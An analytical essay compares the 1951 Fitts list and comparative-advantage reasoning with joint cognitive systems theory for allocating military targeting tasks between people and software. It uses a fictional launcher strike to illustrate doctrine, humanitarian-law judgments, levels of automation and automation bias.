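# Fitts Lists and Joint Cognitive Systems: Two Ways to Divide Military Targeting Between Humans and Machines

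## How targeting works and what it means to divide its tasks

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders share that work, and software does a growing part of it. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the US armed forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to host, manage and in some cases automate their targeting workflows, and that Israel keeps AI-enabled databases that track thousands of potential targets.

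If software can find and classify a vehicle in an image, which parts of an attack should people still do? Engineers have long answered such questions by listing the tasks, asking whether a person or a machine does each one better, and assigning them accordingly. The method goes back to a list that a group under the American psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. A rival school, joint cognitive systems, argues that it is a mistake to ask this about each task separately, because the tasks depend on one another. Both schools make claims about particular tasks, so it helps to know the tasks in an attack first.

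### The targeting cycle

*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) sets out US doctrine for targeting in operations that combine several armed services. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* chart of March 2025 still lists the publication but gives no edition date. The doctrine defines a target as an entity or object that does something for the adversary and that a commander might act against. A target matters only to the extent that acting against it would serve the commander's objectives. The targeting cycle has six phases.

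| Phase | Who does what | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent | The commander sets the aims, the priorities among targets and the criteria for identifying them | Guidance for all later phases |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Analysts study the enemy's systems, build a file on each candidate and check it against the intelligence, the law and the guidance | Lists of validated targets and a draft order of priority |
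| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons or other means to each target's weak points and estimate the effects, including civilian harm | Feasible pairings of means and target |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves, changes or rejects the draft list, and planners assign forces | Orders to units |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Units plan in detail, confirm the target and act | The attack |
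| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts judge the damage, the performance of the weapon and any harm to civilians | Reports, and advice on striking again |

The phases overlap and loop back. NATO's cycle is much the same, and Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes how it works in practice. Ekelhof, a legal scholar, attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. She reports that much of the work happens before any weapon is launched. Analysis of one enemy system, such as an oil refinery, can take many months, and she says intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90 percent of all targeting. She divides phase 2 into analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritization, but says these are "in practice not easily separable".

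Some targets must be dealt with before the full cycle can be completed, so doctrine separates deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about and have prepared for, while dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. Dynamic targeting follows a quicker sequence inside phase 5: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Planned targets go through the same six steps, mostly to confirm decisions that commanders have already made.

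### A strike on a suspected missile launcher

The doctrine lists the transporter erector launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, as one component of a missile force. Other components include resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command links, weather radars and roads. The strike described here is fictional but follows the doctrine's steps.

In phase 1 the commander has put launchers among the time-sensitive targets, which get the highest priority when they appear. In phase 2 analysts have spent months studying the missile force and have marked stretches of forest road where launchers might deploy. Nobody knows where a given launcher will be on a given day, so planners have prepared an attack without fixing its time. The doctrine's term for a target planned this way is "on-call".

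*Find.* A drone passes over one of the marked roads and its camera records a long vehicle under trees, 400 metres from a farm. So far this is only sensing. An analyst or a program must then infer that the shape could be a launcher. The staff can match it to the planned attack, treat it as a new target that needs quick action, pass it to the slower deliberate process, keep looking, or drop it and perhaps enter it on the no-strike list, which records objects that forces may not attack.

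*Fix.* The staff points more sensors at the vehicle to establish its position and identity. Sensors can measure the position, but the identity has to be inferred from shape, emissions and behaviour. The inference can be wrong, because a fuel tanker or a mobile crane has a similar outline and the enemy may use camouflage. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence is enough for positive identification. The staff also estimates how long the vehicle will stay within reach.

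In the *track* step, sensors follow the vehicle as it moves. If it goes behind a barn and a long vehicle comes out the other side, somebody must judge whether it is the same one. If the sensors lose the vehicle, the staff will probably have to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step too. Tracking also takes sensors away from other work, so somebody must decide which work has priority. Each time the vehicle moves, the time left must be estimated again.

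*Target.* Most of the decisions are made in this step. Operations staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may fire. They use the vehicle's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall to work out which weapon would destroy it and how many are needed; planners call this weaponeering. They estimate the harm to people at the farm and make sure no friendly forces are in the way. Then someone with the authority approves or refuses the strike. Under the doctrine, neither a casualty estimate alone nor any "mechanistic or numeric process" may settle the matter, and cases that exceed set criteria for civilian harm go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

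In the *engage* step, the order goes to an aircraft or a missile battery, whose crew must receive and understand it. Identification continues during the engagement. The crew and the controlling headquarters now need to watch for changes, such as a tractor with two people on it coming down the road. The remaining decision is whether to continue or break off.

In the *assess* step, sensors record the impact, and analysts infer whether the weapon hit and, separately, whether the launcher could still fire. Harm to civilians is harder to establish from the air, and Ekelhof points out that it may take an inspection on the ground. The commander then decides whether to strike again. That can happen quickly after a confirmed miss, but otherwise staffs generally wait for a fuller assessment.

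Sensors and intelligence staff do most of the work in the find, fix, track and assess steps, while the target and engage steps require more people, forces and decisions. A single aircraft with sensors and weapons may be able to carry out all six steps, with much less time spent on coordination, or several headquarters may share them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of care to quick strikes as to planned ones, but accept that staffs may know the target of a quick strike in less detail.

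Each step also uses the results of the previous ones. Suppose the vehicle is a tanker that the analyst has mistaken for a launcher. The strike will hit the wrong target even if the weapon calculation and the estimate of harm to the farm are both accurate.

### The three legal judgments

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires anyone who attacks to make three judgments. The rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which opened for signature in 1977, and in customary law, which also binds states that are not party to the protocol, such as the United States.

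Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

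Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm, such as verifying the target or choosing another weapon. Attackers must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful.

In the launcher strike, distinction depends heavily on the identification at the fix step, but a target's status can change afterwards. A school that troops occupy, for example, may be a military objective and may cease to be one when they leave. Proportionality requires an estimate of harm to the farm, which is calculated, and a judgment of what destroying this launcher today is worth, which depends on the commander's aims in phase 1 and can't be measured from the vehicle. Precautions apply from the first planning to the moment of impact.

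### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

Machines enter the targeting cycle in two main forms, autonomous weapon systems and decision support systems. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the two. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. A decision support system is software that gives people information they use to make their own decisions. It may describe (flag a vehicle in an image), predict (forecast where a unit will move), or recommend (suggest a target or a weapon).

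Autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ in how much of the targeting cycle they cover. Blanchard and Bruun condense the cycle into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing it. Autonomous weapons act only in mission execution, where they identify, select and engage targets. Decision support systems work in several phases. Some reportedly nominate people as targets because their movements resemble those of other suspects. Others help to choose a munition, track a target's whereabouts or assess the damage afterwards. Meaningful AI support for setting goals is probably still mostly an aspiration. Software can also help estimate civilian harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Targeting Workbench, a Palantir application used by the US Air Force, whose AI tools can scan documents,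 videos and other unstructured material for signs of civilians.

In the launcher strike, an operator using an autonomous weapon might send out a munition that carries a stored profile of a launcher and let it patrol the forest road for two hours. The operator chooses the type of target, the area and the period, and the munition's software matches the profile to a particular vehicle. The operator also makes the legal judgments before activation, and they have to stay valid for two hours while people come and go at the farm. With decision support, the program marks the vehicle, ranks it above others and proposes a missile, and an officer decides whether to attack that vehicle at that moment. A false identification by the munition leads straight to an attack unless something prevents it, while one by the program does harm only if the officer acts on it.

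That second route involves automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Blanchard and Bruun adopt a formulation by the political scientist Ingvild Bode that describes trust rather than behavior, in which people place more confidence in the outputs of automated systems than in their own critical deliberation. Under either definition, agreeing with the machine doesn't prove bias, because the machine may be right and the officer may have checked. In the launcher strike, an officer would show automation bias by approving the missile because of the label "launcher" when an available second image showed a tanker.

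The distinction between decision support systems and autonomous weapons is not always clear. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Its classification therefore depends on its settings and the orders in force. Blanchard and Bruun say that a decision support system also serves as a *de facto* autonomous weapon if its users work so fast or trust it so much that they approve whatever it recommends. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class targeting automation as decision support and advise commanders to automate the steps of the cycle where possible, while keeping up due diligence in analysis.

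### Two frames for dividing the work

A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, regardless of who or what does it. Detecting a vehicle and estimating civilian harm are examples. Function allocation means deciding which functions go to people, which to machines and which to both. A joint cognitive system is a set of people and machines that an analyst treats as one unit pursuing a goal. The analyst judges the unit by how well it keeps control of its situation.

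The first frame, which descends from the Fitts list, compares humans and machines on each task and assigns it to the better performer. Software might search images for longer than any analyst, and an officer might be the better judge of whether a launcher is worth the risk to a farm. A refinement from economics, comparative advantage, assigns each task to whichever party gives up least by doing it. An officer who is better than the software at both jobs may still do best to leave the searching to it. Planners often think this way. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, proposes mapping AI capabilities to discrete phases of the targeting cycle. Policies that reserve certain decisions for people follow the same approach.

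The second frame starts from interdependence, meaning that how well one party does its task depends on what the other does or shows. Its proponents expect a new machine to change the work that remains for people, and they call the belief that it leaves this work unchanged the substitution myth. In the launcher strike, they would ask whether the officer can tell what the label "launcher" is based on, whether there is time to look again, and whether anyone can still stop the missile when the tractor appears on the road. They would treat the officer, the software, the crew and the procedures as a single unit to design and test.

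## The 1951 Fitts list and the argument from comparative advantage

The list behind the first frame comes from a research plan for air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951). The US Air Navigation Development Board was planning a new control system and paid for a study of its human side. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited the study and wrote it with nine other psychologists from universities and Air Force laboratories. The ten did most of the work in the summer of 1950. The proposed research covered displays, voice communication, the view from the cockpit and much else. The list fills less than a page near the end of the third chapter.

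In that chapter the group asked what people would do in a control system that nobody had built yet, and considered four possibilities. Machines could do everything, machines could run the system while people monitored them, people could perform a few critical functions and leave the rest to semi-automatic machinery, or people could keep primary control with help from better displays, computers and communication links. To choose among these, the group wanted to know what people and machines each do better, and it summarized the knowledge of the day in eleven statements. The right-hand column of the table illustrates each statement with an example from the launcher strike.

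| Better in 1951 | Ability | Where it might matter in the launcher strike |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Noticing a faint glint under the trees |
| Humans | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Recognizing a launcher from an odd angle |
| Humans | Improvising and using flexible procedures | Finding another way to follow the vehicle when a sensor fails |
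| Humans | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Remembering that a fuel tanker used this road last year |
| Humans | Reasoning inductively | Inferring from scattered sightings how the enemy moves launchers |
| Humans | Exercising judgment | Handling a case that no procedure quite fits |
| Machines | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Steering the missile |
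| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Searching hours of drone video |
| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Holding the vehicle's latest coordinates |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | Calculating how many weapons would destroy it |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | Tracking forty vehicles while updating their positions on a map |

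Measurements supported some of the statements. For example, the eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. The group described other statements as "little better than informed opinions". It compared people only with "present-day machines" and added that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later.

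Fitts and colleagues offered the list as a starting point for research, not as an instruction to assign each function to whichever party performed it better. De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that such an instruction is the literal reading of the list. Lists of this kind were later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and other writers drew up versions for weapons.

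### Doubts about monitoring, skill and passive work

A few pages before the list, the group explained why it thought people make poor monitors. It called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert and, citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth, said that people whose tasks include long quiet periods become inattentive and bored and sometimes fall asleep. Even an alert monitor might react badly when the equipment failed, because nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic just before it began. The group proposed that machines monitor people instead, as on the railways, where men kept the trains moving and mostly automatic equipment guarded against collisions.

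An officer who spends a whole shift watching software label vehicles correctly would be doing the kind of work Fitts and his colleagues warned about. Under their alternative, the software would block a strike order whenever the aim point matched an entry on the no-strike list. They knew others might disagree, since men did monitor electrical substations. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the study, wrote in his foreword that experiments could settle the question.

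The group also advised that a human task should provide activity and be interesting in itself. Activity keeps people alert, aware of the situation and in practice. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control. *The generative paradox* (2026) applies a similar concern to AI and treats the ability that people keep or lose as one outcome of an allocation. Someone may understand a result that AI helped to produce and still be unable to reconstruct it. Image analysts who only confirm labels could end up in that position, and a headquarters that counted only the images they processed each month would not notice.

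Fitts and colleagues also did not expect automation to remove human error, because people still have to calibrate and maintain the machines. In the launcher strike, a technician who loads the wrong vehicle profile into an autonomous munition makes such an error before the munition leaves the ground.

In a 1962 article that de Winter and Dodou quote, Fitts said that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Yet de Winter and Dodou also cite a 1997 review that found the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for function allocation. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, still saw little progress in balancing functions between humans and computers.

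### Better performance and comparative advantage

Read literally, the list assigns each function to the better performer. This rule is easily confused with comparative advantage, which economists trace to David Ricardo's 1817 analysis of trade. Comparative advantage considers what each party gives up by taking on a function, so it can assign the function to the worse performer.

A hypothetical headquarters has one machine and one analyst. Either can screen drone images for vehicles or assess whether civilians are near a target.

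| | Images screened in an hour | or civilian-presence assessments made in an hour | Images forgone for each assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 600 | 60 | 10 |
| Analyst | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The machine is thirty times as fast as the analyst at screening images and six times as fast at making assessments, so the better-performer rule assigns it both jobs and leaves the analyst idle. But the machine could screen ten images in the minute it takes to make an assessment, while the analyst could screen only two in the six minutes an assessment takes. The analyst therefore has the comparative advantage in assessment.

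Suppose the headquarters needs ten assessments an hour. The machine can make them in ten minutes and screen 500 images in the other fifty, while the analyst screens twenty over the hour, for a total of 520. If the analyst spends the hour making the assessments instead, the machine can screen 600 images. The headquarters therefore screens eighty more images an hour by giving the assessments to the analyst, who is six times slower at them than the machine.

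Fitts and colleagues came close to the argument from comparative advantage. They wrote that for any fixed amount of money there is probably one combination of human and machine elements that gives the greatest efficiency, and then left economic questions aside. Their list compares only how well humans and machines perform, so a designer can't tell from it what else the machine could be doing.

The argument holds only if machine time is scarce. Suppose only 300 images arrive each hour. The machine screens them in thirty minutes, makes the ten assessments in another ten and has twenty minutes left over, so the analyst adds nothing to the output. Much the same is true if the headquarters can run a second copy of the software, which takes only more computing power. Machine time is therefore probably scarce less often for software than for an aircraft or a radar, though a forward headquarters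 may be short of computers, power or bandwidth.

The calculation also leaves out the harm that errors cause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that when civilians are present the machine overlooks them in one case in fifty and the analyst in one case in twenty. In a hundred such cases the machine would miss two groups of civilians and the analyst five. A hundred assessments take the analyst ten hours, so the division that comparative advantage recommends would gain 800 images and miss three more groups of civilians. With the error rates reversed, it would gain the same 800 images and miss three fewer groups. The calculation doesn't determine how many images are worth one missed group, so a commander would have to judge that within the limits set by the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

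### The list as a theory of automation

De Winter and Dodou defend the list by treating it as a scientific theory. They argue that its purpose is to explain or predict which functions designers automate, not to guide engineering decisions. They judge it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use to assess models.

The plausibility of the list's assumptions is open to question because it leaves out job satisfaction, learning, the connections between functions and the tasks that neither people nor machines do well. De Winter and Dodou grant this, but they reply that every model simplifies and that the list captures the most important regularity, which is that designers automate a function when a machine surpasses people at it in precision, power, speed or cost, and otherwise have little reason to. Models with more variables tend to apply to fewer cases. One of their examples is a model for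 deciding how long a car should wait between messages to the driver. It requires intricate calculations based on the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road, and they doubt that it would work outside a laboratory.

On explanatory adequacy, they say the eleven statements are consistent with one another and draw on what psychologists knew about overload, boredom and memory. On interpretability and simplicity, they note that the list has no equations or linked functions, and they suspect this is a main reason for its success.

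The list is descriptively adequate if it matches how real systems divide the work, and it roughly does. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines usually gather data and run automatic controls, while people diagnose, plan and decide. De Winter and Dodou are less sure that the list generalizes, at least over time. It covers both physical and mental work, but by 2011 computers could surpass people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognizing faces and reading lips. De Winter and Dodou answered that people in highly automated systems still kept track of the bigger picture and that human pilots would remain important for the foreseeable future.

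A theory like this can be right and still be of little help to a designer. Designers may usually have automated whatever machines did faster or more cheaply, but that doesn't show they were right to, and a military staff deciding how to use target-recognition software needs to know whether it should automate a task. De Winter and Dodou also write that a function "must be automated" when the machine surpasses the human, which is advice, not a prediction. They include cost as well, and if being cheaper counts as surpassing people, the theory can predict that designers will give a job to the worse performer.

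### Jordan's objection

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in the existing lists were all correct but objected to comparing people with machines. To make the comparison, he argued, engineers have to describe the person in the terms they use for machines. But once they can describe a human function in those terms, they can generally build a machine that performs it more efficiently, and so they end up trying to "design the man out of the system". Jordan saw people as flexible but inconsistent and machines as consistent but inflexible, and critics who followed him held that designers should make the two complement each other.

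Fitts had made much the same point a year earlier, in the article that contains his verdict on the list. He argued that if we understand how a person performs a function, we should be able to use that understanding as a model to build a machine that performs it as well or better. If we can't build one, that shows only that we don't yet understand the psychology. On this view, the human side of the list consists of functions that psychologists have not yet explained, and it should shrink as they learn more.

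De Winter and Dodou reply that the argument is fallacious, because the list credits people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanically. Their example is inductive reasoning, which no machine could do in 1951. But later in the same article they note that machine learning has since enabled computers to reason inductively. Their reply therefore applies to an ability only until engineers find a way to build it, as they had begun to do for induction.

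Comparative advantage gives a better answer to Jordan, but only while machine time is scarce. Under that condition, a person still adds to the output even if the machine outperforms them at everything. When machine time isn't scarce, output alone gives no reason to keep the person, and any argument for a human in the attack has to rest on something else, such as the law, the consequences of errors or the need for somebody to answer for the result.

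Later critics went further than Jordan. Dekker and Woods, for example, advised designers to stop asking who does what. De Winter and Dodou object that theories of complementarity do not give explicit answers about whether to automate a function. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, add that systems thinking risks relating everything to everything else, which would leave nothing testable.

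### Levels and stages of automation

The list gives each function to one party, but people and machines can also share a function. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for this, which runs from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time, and at level 7, it acts and then informs the person. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), a framework for work with generative AI, sets out twenty levels of decision authority.

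A single level can make a large difference in the launcher strike. If the software proposes firing a missile while the officer is busy with another call, nothing happens at level 5 until the officer returns, whereas at level 6 the missile launches when the time for a veto runs out.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a system's work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. The table shows these stages for the launcher strike.

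| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | An analyst steers the drone's camera | Software steers the cameras and filters what analysts see |
| Information analysis | An analyst compares the vehicle with reference photographs | Software labels the vehicle and estimates how certain the label is |
| Decision making | An officer weighs the options without a recommendation | Software ranks the targets and selects a missile |
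| Action implementation | A crew launches the weapon and guides it | The weapon launches and homes in on the vehicle |

A headquarters can leave the decision stage entirely to an officer while automating the acquisition and analysis stages almost completely. The officer then decides freely, but only about vehicles that software has found and from images that software has selected. A rule that reserves the decision to strike for a person does not limit how far the other stages are automated.

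Other researchers have proposed dynamic allocation, in which the division changes while the work goes on. Software could take over image screening when an analyst's workload passed some limit and hand it back later. That raises the question of who decides when to switch. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a research review, cites earlier studies which suggest that one kind of joint work is most effective when the AI delegates tasks to people rather than the reverse. In targeting, this would mean that software chose which cases an officer saw. If it mistook a tanker for a launcher and rated that identification as certain, an officer might never see the image.

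### How the statements have aged

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 crowdsourced online respondents in 103 countries whether humans surpass machines or machines surpass humans on each of the eleven statements. The results put machines ahead in detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities that the 1951 group had credited to people. De Winter and Hancock add that the 1951 group anticipated some of these disagreements, acknowledging, for example, that machines can respond to energy that human eyes and ears miss. However, the survey measured opinions in 2015, which are no guide to how today's software performs.

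Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) studied physical work in *Fitts' List Revisited*. They had 26 people use a tool on the end of a robot arm to grind simulated damage off a flat screen. Pressing harder removed the damage faster, but pressing on undamaged areas created new damage. The participants tried four arrangements: doing everything themselves, guiding the tool while the robot pressed, pressing while the robot guided it, and supervising a robot that did both and sometimes made mistakes.

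The person and robot caused significantly less new damage when the person guided and the robot pressed than when they swapped roles. Participants also found that arrangement less physically demanding and less frustrating. The list predicts this, since it credits machines with applying force smoothly and precisely. It does not cover the effect on autonomy, which participants felt much less of when the robot took over the guiding than when it took over the pressing. The task was designed to split neatly into two parts, whereas Ekelhof found that the parts of target development are hard to separate in practice.

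The 1951 statement about perception no longer holds as a general rule. Fitts and colleagues meant the ability to recognize your own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, and wrote that engineers had not built instruments that versatile. Software that classifies vehicles in images now does similar work.

De Winter and Eisma asked a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to rate nine instrument dials on eight statements. Its ratings correlated strongly with the errors and reading times that Grether, one of the 1951 report's ten authors, had published in 1949 for 176 people. The result is suggestive, but it rests on only nine dials, and the model's training data may have included the 1949 study. De Winter and Eisma leave open how far the model understands the dials. A headquarters would have to give analysts and software the same images to test whether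 analysts are still better at spotting a camouflaged launcher under trees.

The group said that nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, which is no longer true because of machine learning. It is harder to say whether people are still better at it. According to *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming*, earlier studies saw people as better suited to creative, intuitive or strategic roles, but generative AI has blurred that division by showing substantial creative ability. This evidence is indirect, because creativity is not the same as induction. But a designer can no longer reserve a task for people just because it is inductive.

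The evidence on judgment comes from people working with AI. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which consultants used a 2023 AI system. On eighteen creative and analytical subtasks, consultants with the AI completed 12 percent more tasks than those without it, and the quality of their work was over 40 percent higher. On another task, which required critical judgment that the system could not reliably supply, they were 19 percent less likely to reach the correct answer. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so this result is weak evidence about what current systems can do. It is better evidence that people can go wrong by relying on a tool for a task that it handles badly. Some successful users divided the work between themselves and the AI, while others combined their work with the AI's throughout the task.

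Fitts and colleagues also meant something narrower by "judgment" than the law of war requires. They meant the ability to draw on experiences that resemble the present situation without quite matching it, as an experienced controller does in an unfamiliar emergency. Software with a large store of past strikes might become better at this than any officer. But proportionality also requires deciding how much harm to the people at the farm could be justified by destroying this launcher. Remembering past strikes can inform that decision but doesn't settle it, and none of the eleven statements is about decisions of that kind.

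## The joint cognitive systems argument against dividing tasks

The 1951 statements describe what people and machines can do when studied separately. The joint cognitive systems school objects that in a headquarters, people and machines work together. The officer judges a launcher from images that software has selected, and the software's label affects the outcome only through what the officer does with it.

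### From cognitive systems to joint systems

The school dates from 1983, when Erik Hollnagel and David Woods published a paper on what they called cognitive systems engineering. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of that paper, contrasts their approach with traditional studies of people and machines, which they say dealt mainly with the physical and physiological level. They define a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of the world to do so. People and some software fit this definition. According to *engineering cognitive systems* (2017), Hollnagel later explained that the name can mean either systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems, and that he and Woods meant the latter. An engineer could then treat a person and a program together as the thing to design.

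Woods applied the idea to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that produced a diagnosis or other solution from data a person supplied. *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) describes an imaginary one. The user starts a session, enters the data the program asks for, receives a solution, and accepts or overrides it. The designers ask only whether the solution is usually right. But they have also designed the user's job, mostly by leaving the user the tasks the machine doesn't do, which are collecting its data and filtering out its bad answers. If users then reject the answers, the designers blame the users, whereas Woods suspects a poor connection between person and machine.

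He drew on studies of how human advisers helped people at university computer centres. In 1980 Alty and Coombs found that the adviser controlled most of the unsatisfactory sessions. The adviser asked for some facts, thought about them and announced a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the user's. In the better sessions the two worked out together what the problem was. This is only indirect evidence about software, since the advisers and users were all people.

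Woods concluded that a program should help users reach their own decision, for example by criticizing their plan. In the launcher strike, such a program would read the officer's draft order and warn that the image was forty minutes old, or that a smaller missile would be enough.

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, extended the argument to accidents. They used cases from cockpits and operating rooms to show how badly designed computers lead people into mistakes, such as giving a command that is right for one mode of a device while it is in another. Two books by Hollnagel and Woods, published in 2005 and 2006, made the joint system the basic unit for analysing work. The central idea was older than the school. According to its abstract, *Design of joint systems* treats the unity of human and technology as "not new" and links the idea's appeal to a shift in design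 from single products to intelligent environments.

### The human and the machine as one unit

Woods proposed judging the human and the machine by their joint performance, which should exceed what either could achieve alone. He cited formal models of two decision makers in series, in which a machine flags events and a person confirms or rejects each flag. In these models the pair can do much better or much worse than the machine alone. The result depends mainly on how readily the machine flags events, how busy the person is and how the person monitors.

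As an invented example, suppose the drones searching for launchers record 1,000 vehicles an hour, ten of which are launchers. At a strict setting, the software labels twenty vehicles as launchers, and eight of them are. At a loose setting, it labels 180, including all ten launchers. Anyone who grades the software by how many launchers it finds will choose the loose setting.

An officer with one hour to check the labels has three minutes for each at the strict setting and twenty seconds at the loose one. Suppose the officer rejects eleven of every twelve false labels when given three minutes, but only four of every five when given twenty seconds. Then one wrong vehicle gets through at the strict setting and 34 at the loose one. About fourteen of those 34 would get through even if the officer were as accurate as at the strict setting, because the loose setting produces more false labels. The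 other twenty get through because the officer has less time to check each label.

A designer using a Fitts list could predict the fourteen from the error rates of the software and the officer. The joint cognitive systems argument is about the other twenty. The officer's error rate depends on the software's setting, so a designer can't measure it once and use that figure to choose between settings.

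### Automating one task changes the others

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) reject the substitution myth and argue that automating a subtask changes how the work is distributed and creates new dependencies. Their example is writing an essay on a computer instead of with a pencil, which is faster in some respects and slower in others, such as when the power fails. It also calls for different skills. They reproduce Sarter, Woods and Billings's 1997 comparison of automation's promised benefits with actual experience. The right-hand column below adds an example from the launcher strike to each of four rows.

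| Promised benefit | Reported experience | Possible form in the launcher strike |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes work off people | People get new mental work, often at the wrong time | The officer has to check a doubtful label while an aircraft waits for orders |
| The machine focuses attention on the right answer | People have more things to keep track of | The officer follows the label, the track and a queue of other targets |
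| People need less knowledge | People need new knowledge and may lack the context to decide | The officer has to know which tankers the software confuses with launchers |
| People make fewer errors | New errors come from breakdowns in coordination | The crew assumes that the officer checked the image, and the officer assumes that an analyst did |

Bradshaw and colleagues call these experiences empirical results, but their comparison only identifies problems that designers should look for. It does not show how often these problems occur or whether they outweigh the gains.

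Automating one step of targeting can affect another step that people still do themselves, such as estimating civilian harm. Suppose the software crops each image to the area around the labelled vehicle to save the analyst time. The crop leaves out an orchard where a farm's seasonal workers sleep in tents. The planner who estimates the harm uses the map and the images in the target file, and counts only the family of five in the farmhouse. The total would be wrong even if the planner calculated it correctly. An analyst who steered the camera to the vehicle might have noticed the tents on the way.

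Woods and Hollnagel's law of stretched systems holds that people use any improvement to work at a new intensity and tempo. If software halves the time it takes to identify a vehicle, the law predicts that the headquarters will use the saved time to nominate more vehicles, rather than to give officers longer to consider each one. The law is a claim about organizations, and commanders could in principle decide otherwise. A designer who counts on the saved time for checking needs an order that reserves it for that purpose.

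### Strengths and weaknesses that depend on the design

The Fitts list treats abilities as properties that people and machines bring to the job. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this idea in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* because automation changes human practice and makes people adapt their skills and routines. Dekker added in 2005 that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. In the launcher strike, analysts who receive cropped images all day may become very good at spotting false labels and very poor at noticing what lies outside the frame, and neither ability could have been measured before the software arrived.

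Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, objected that the 1951 list focuses on human shortcomings and encourages designs that compensate for them. They proposed replacing it with an "un-Fitts list" of what people and machines need from each other. The table gives the half about machines, with examples from the launcher strike.

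| Limit of the machine | What it needs people to do | In the launcher strike |
|---|---|---|
| It has little sensitivity to context, and only within its own categories | Keep it aligned with the context | Warn that farmers are moving long grain trailers this week |
| It recognizes change only within its categories | Keep it stable when the world changes | Notice that the enemy has started covering launchers with tarpaulins |
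| It adapts poorly, and only towards its set goals | Repair its categories | Add a category for decoys |
| It isn't aware that its model of the world is itself part of the world | Keep the model in line with reality | Consider whether the enemy has learned which shapes the software looks for |

On this list, people are sensitive to context, quick to recognize anomalies, able to adapt and aware that they are working from a model. They build machines to stay informed about events, correct what they perceive through instruments, act on changing situations and keep their own models up to date.

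The un-Fitts list improves on the 1951 list in one respect, because it includes what information people and machines must exchange. For example, someone must be able to enter the news about grain trailers, and the software must be able to use it. But the list also includes general strengths and weaknesses of people and machines, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that design produces them. Its entries can also go out of date, like those of 1951. For example, software that interprets pictures and text together can take in context that the programs of 2002 could not.

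The same is true of an assurance by Bradshaw and colleagues that machines will remain limited in the generality of their abilities "for the foreseeable future". An argument for joint design that relies on this becomes weaker as machines improve. But the argument from the officer's twenty seconds holds however good the software is, as long as someone has to check the output.

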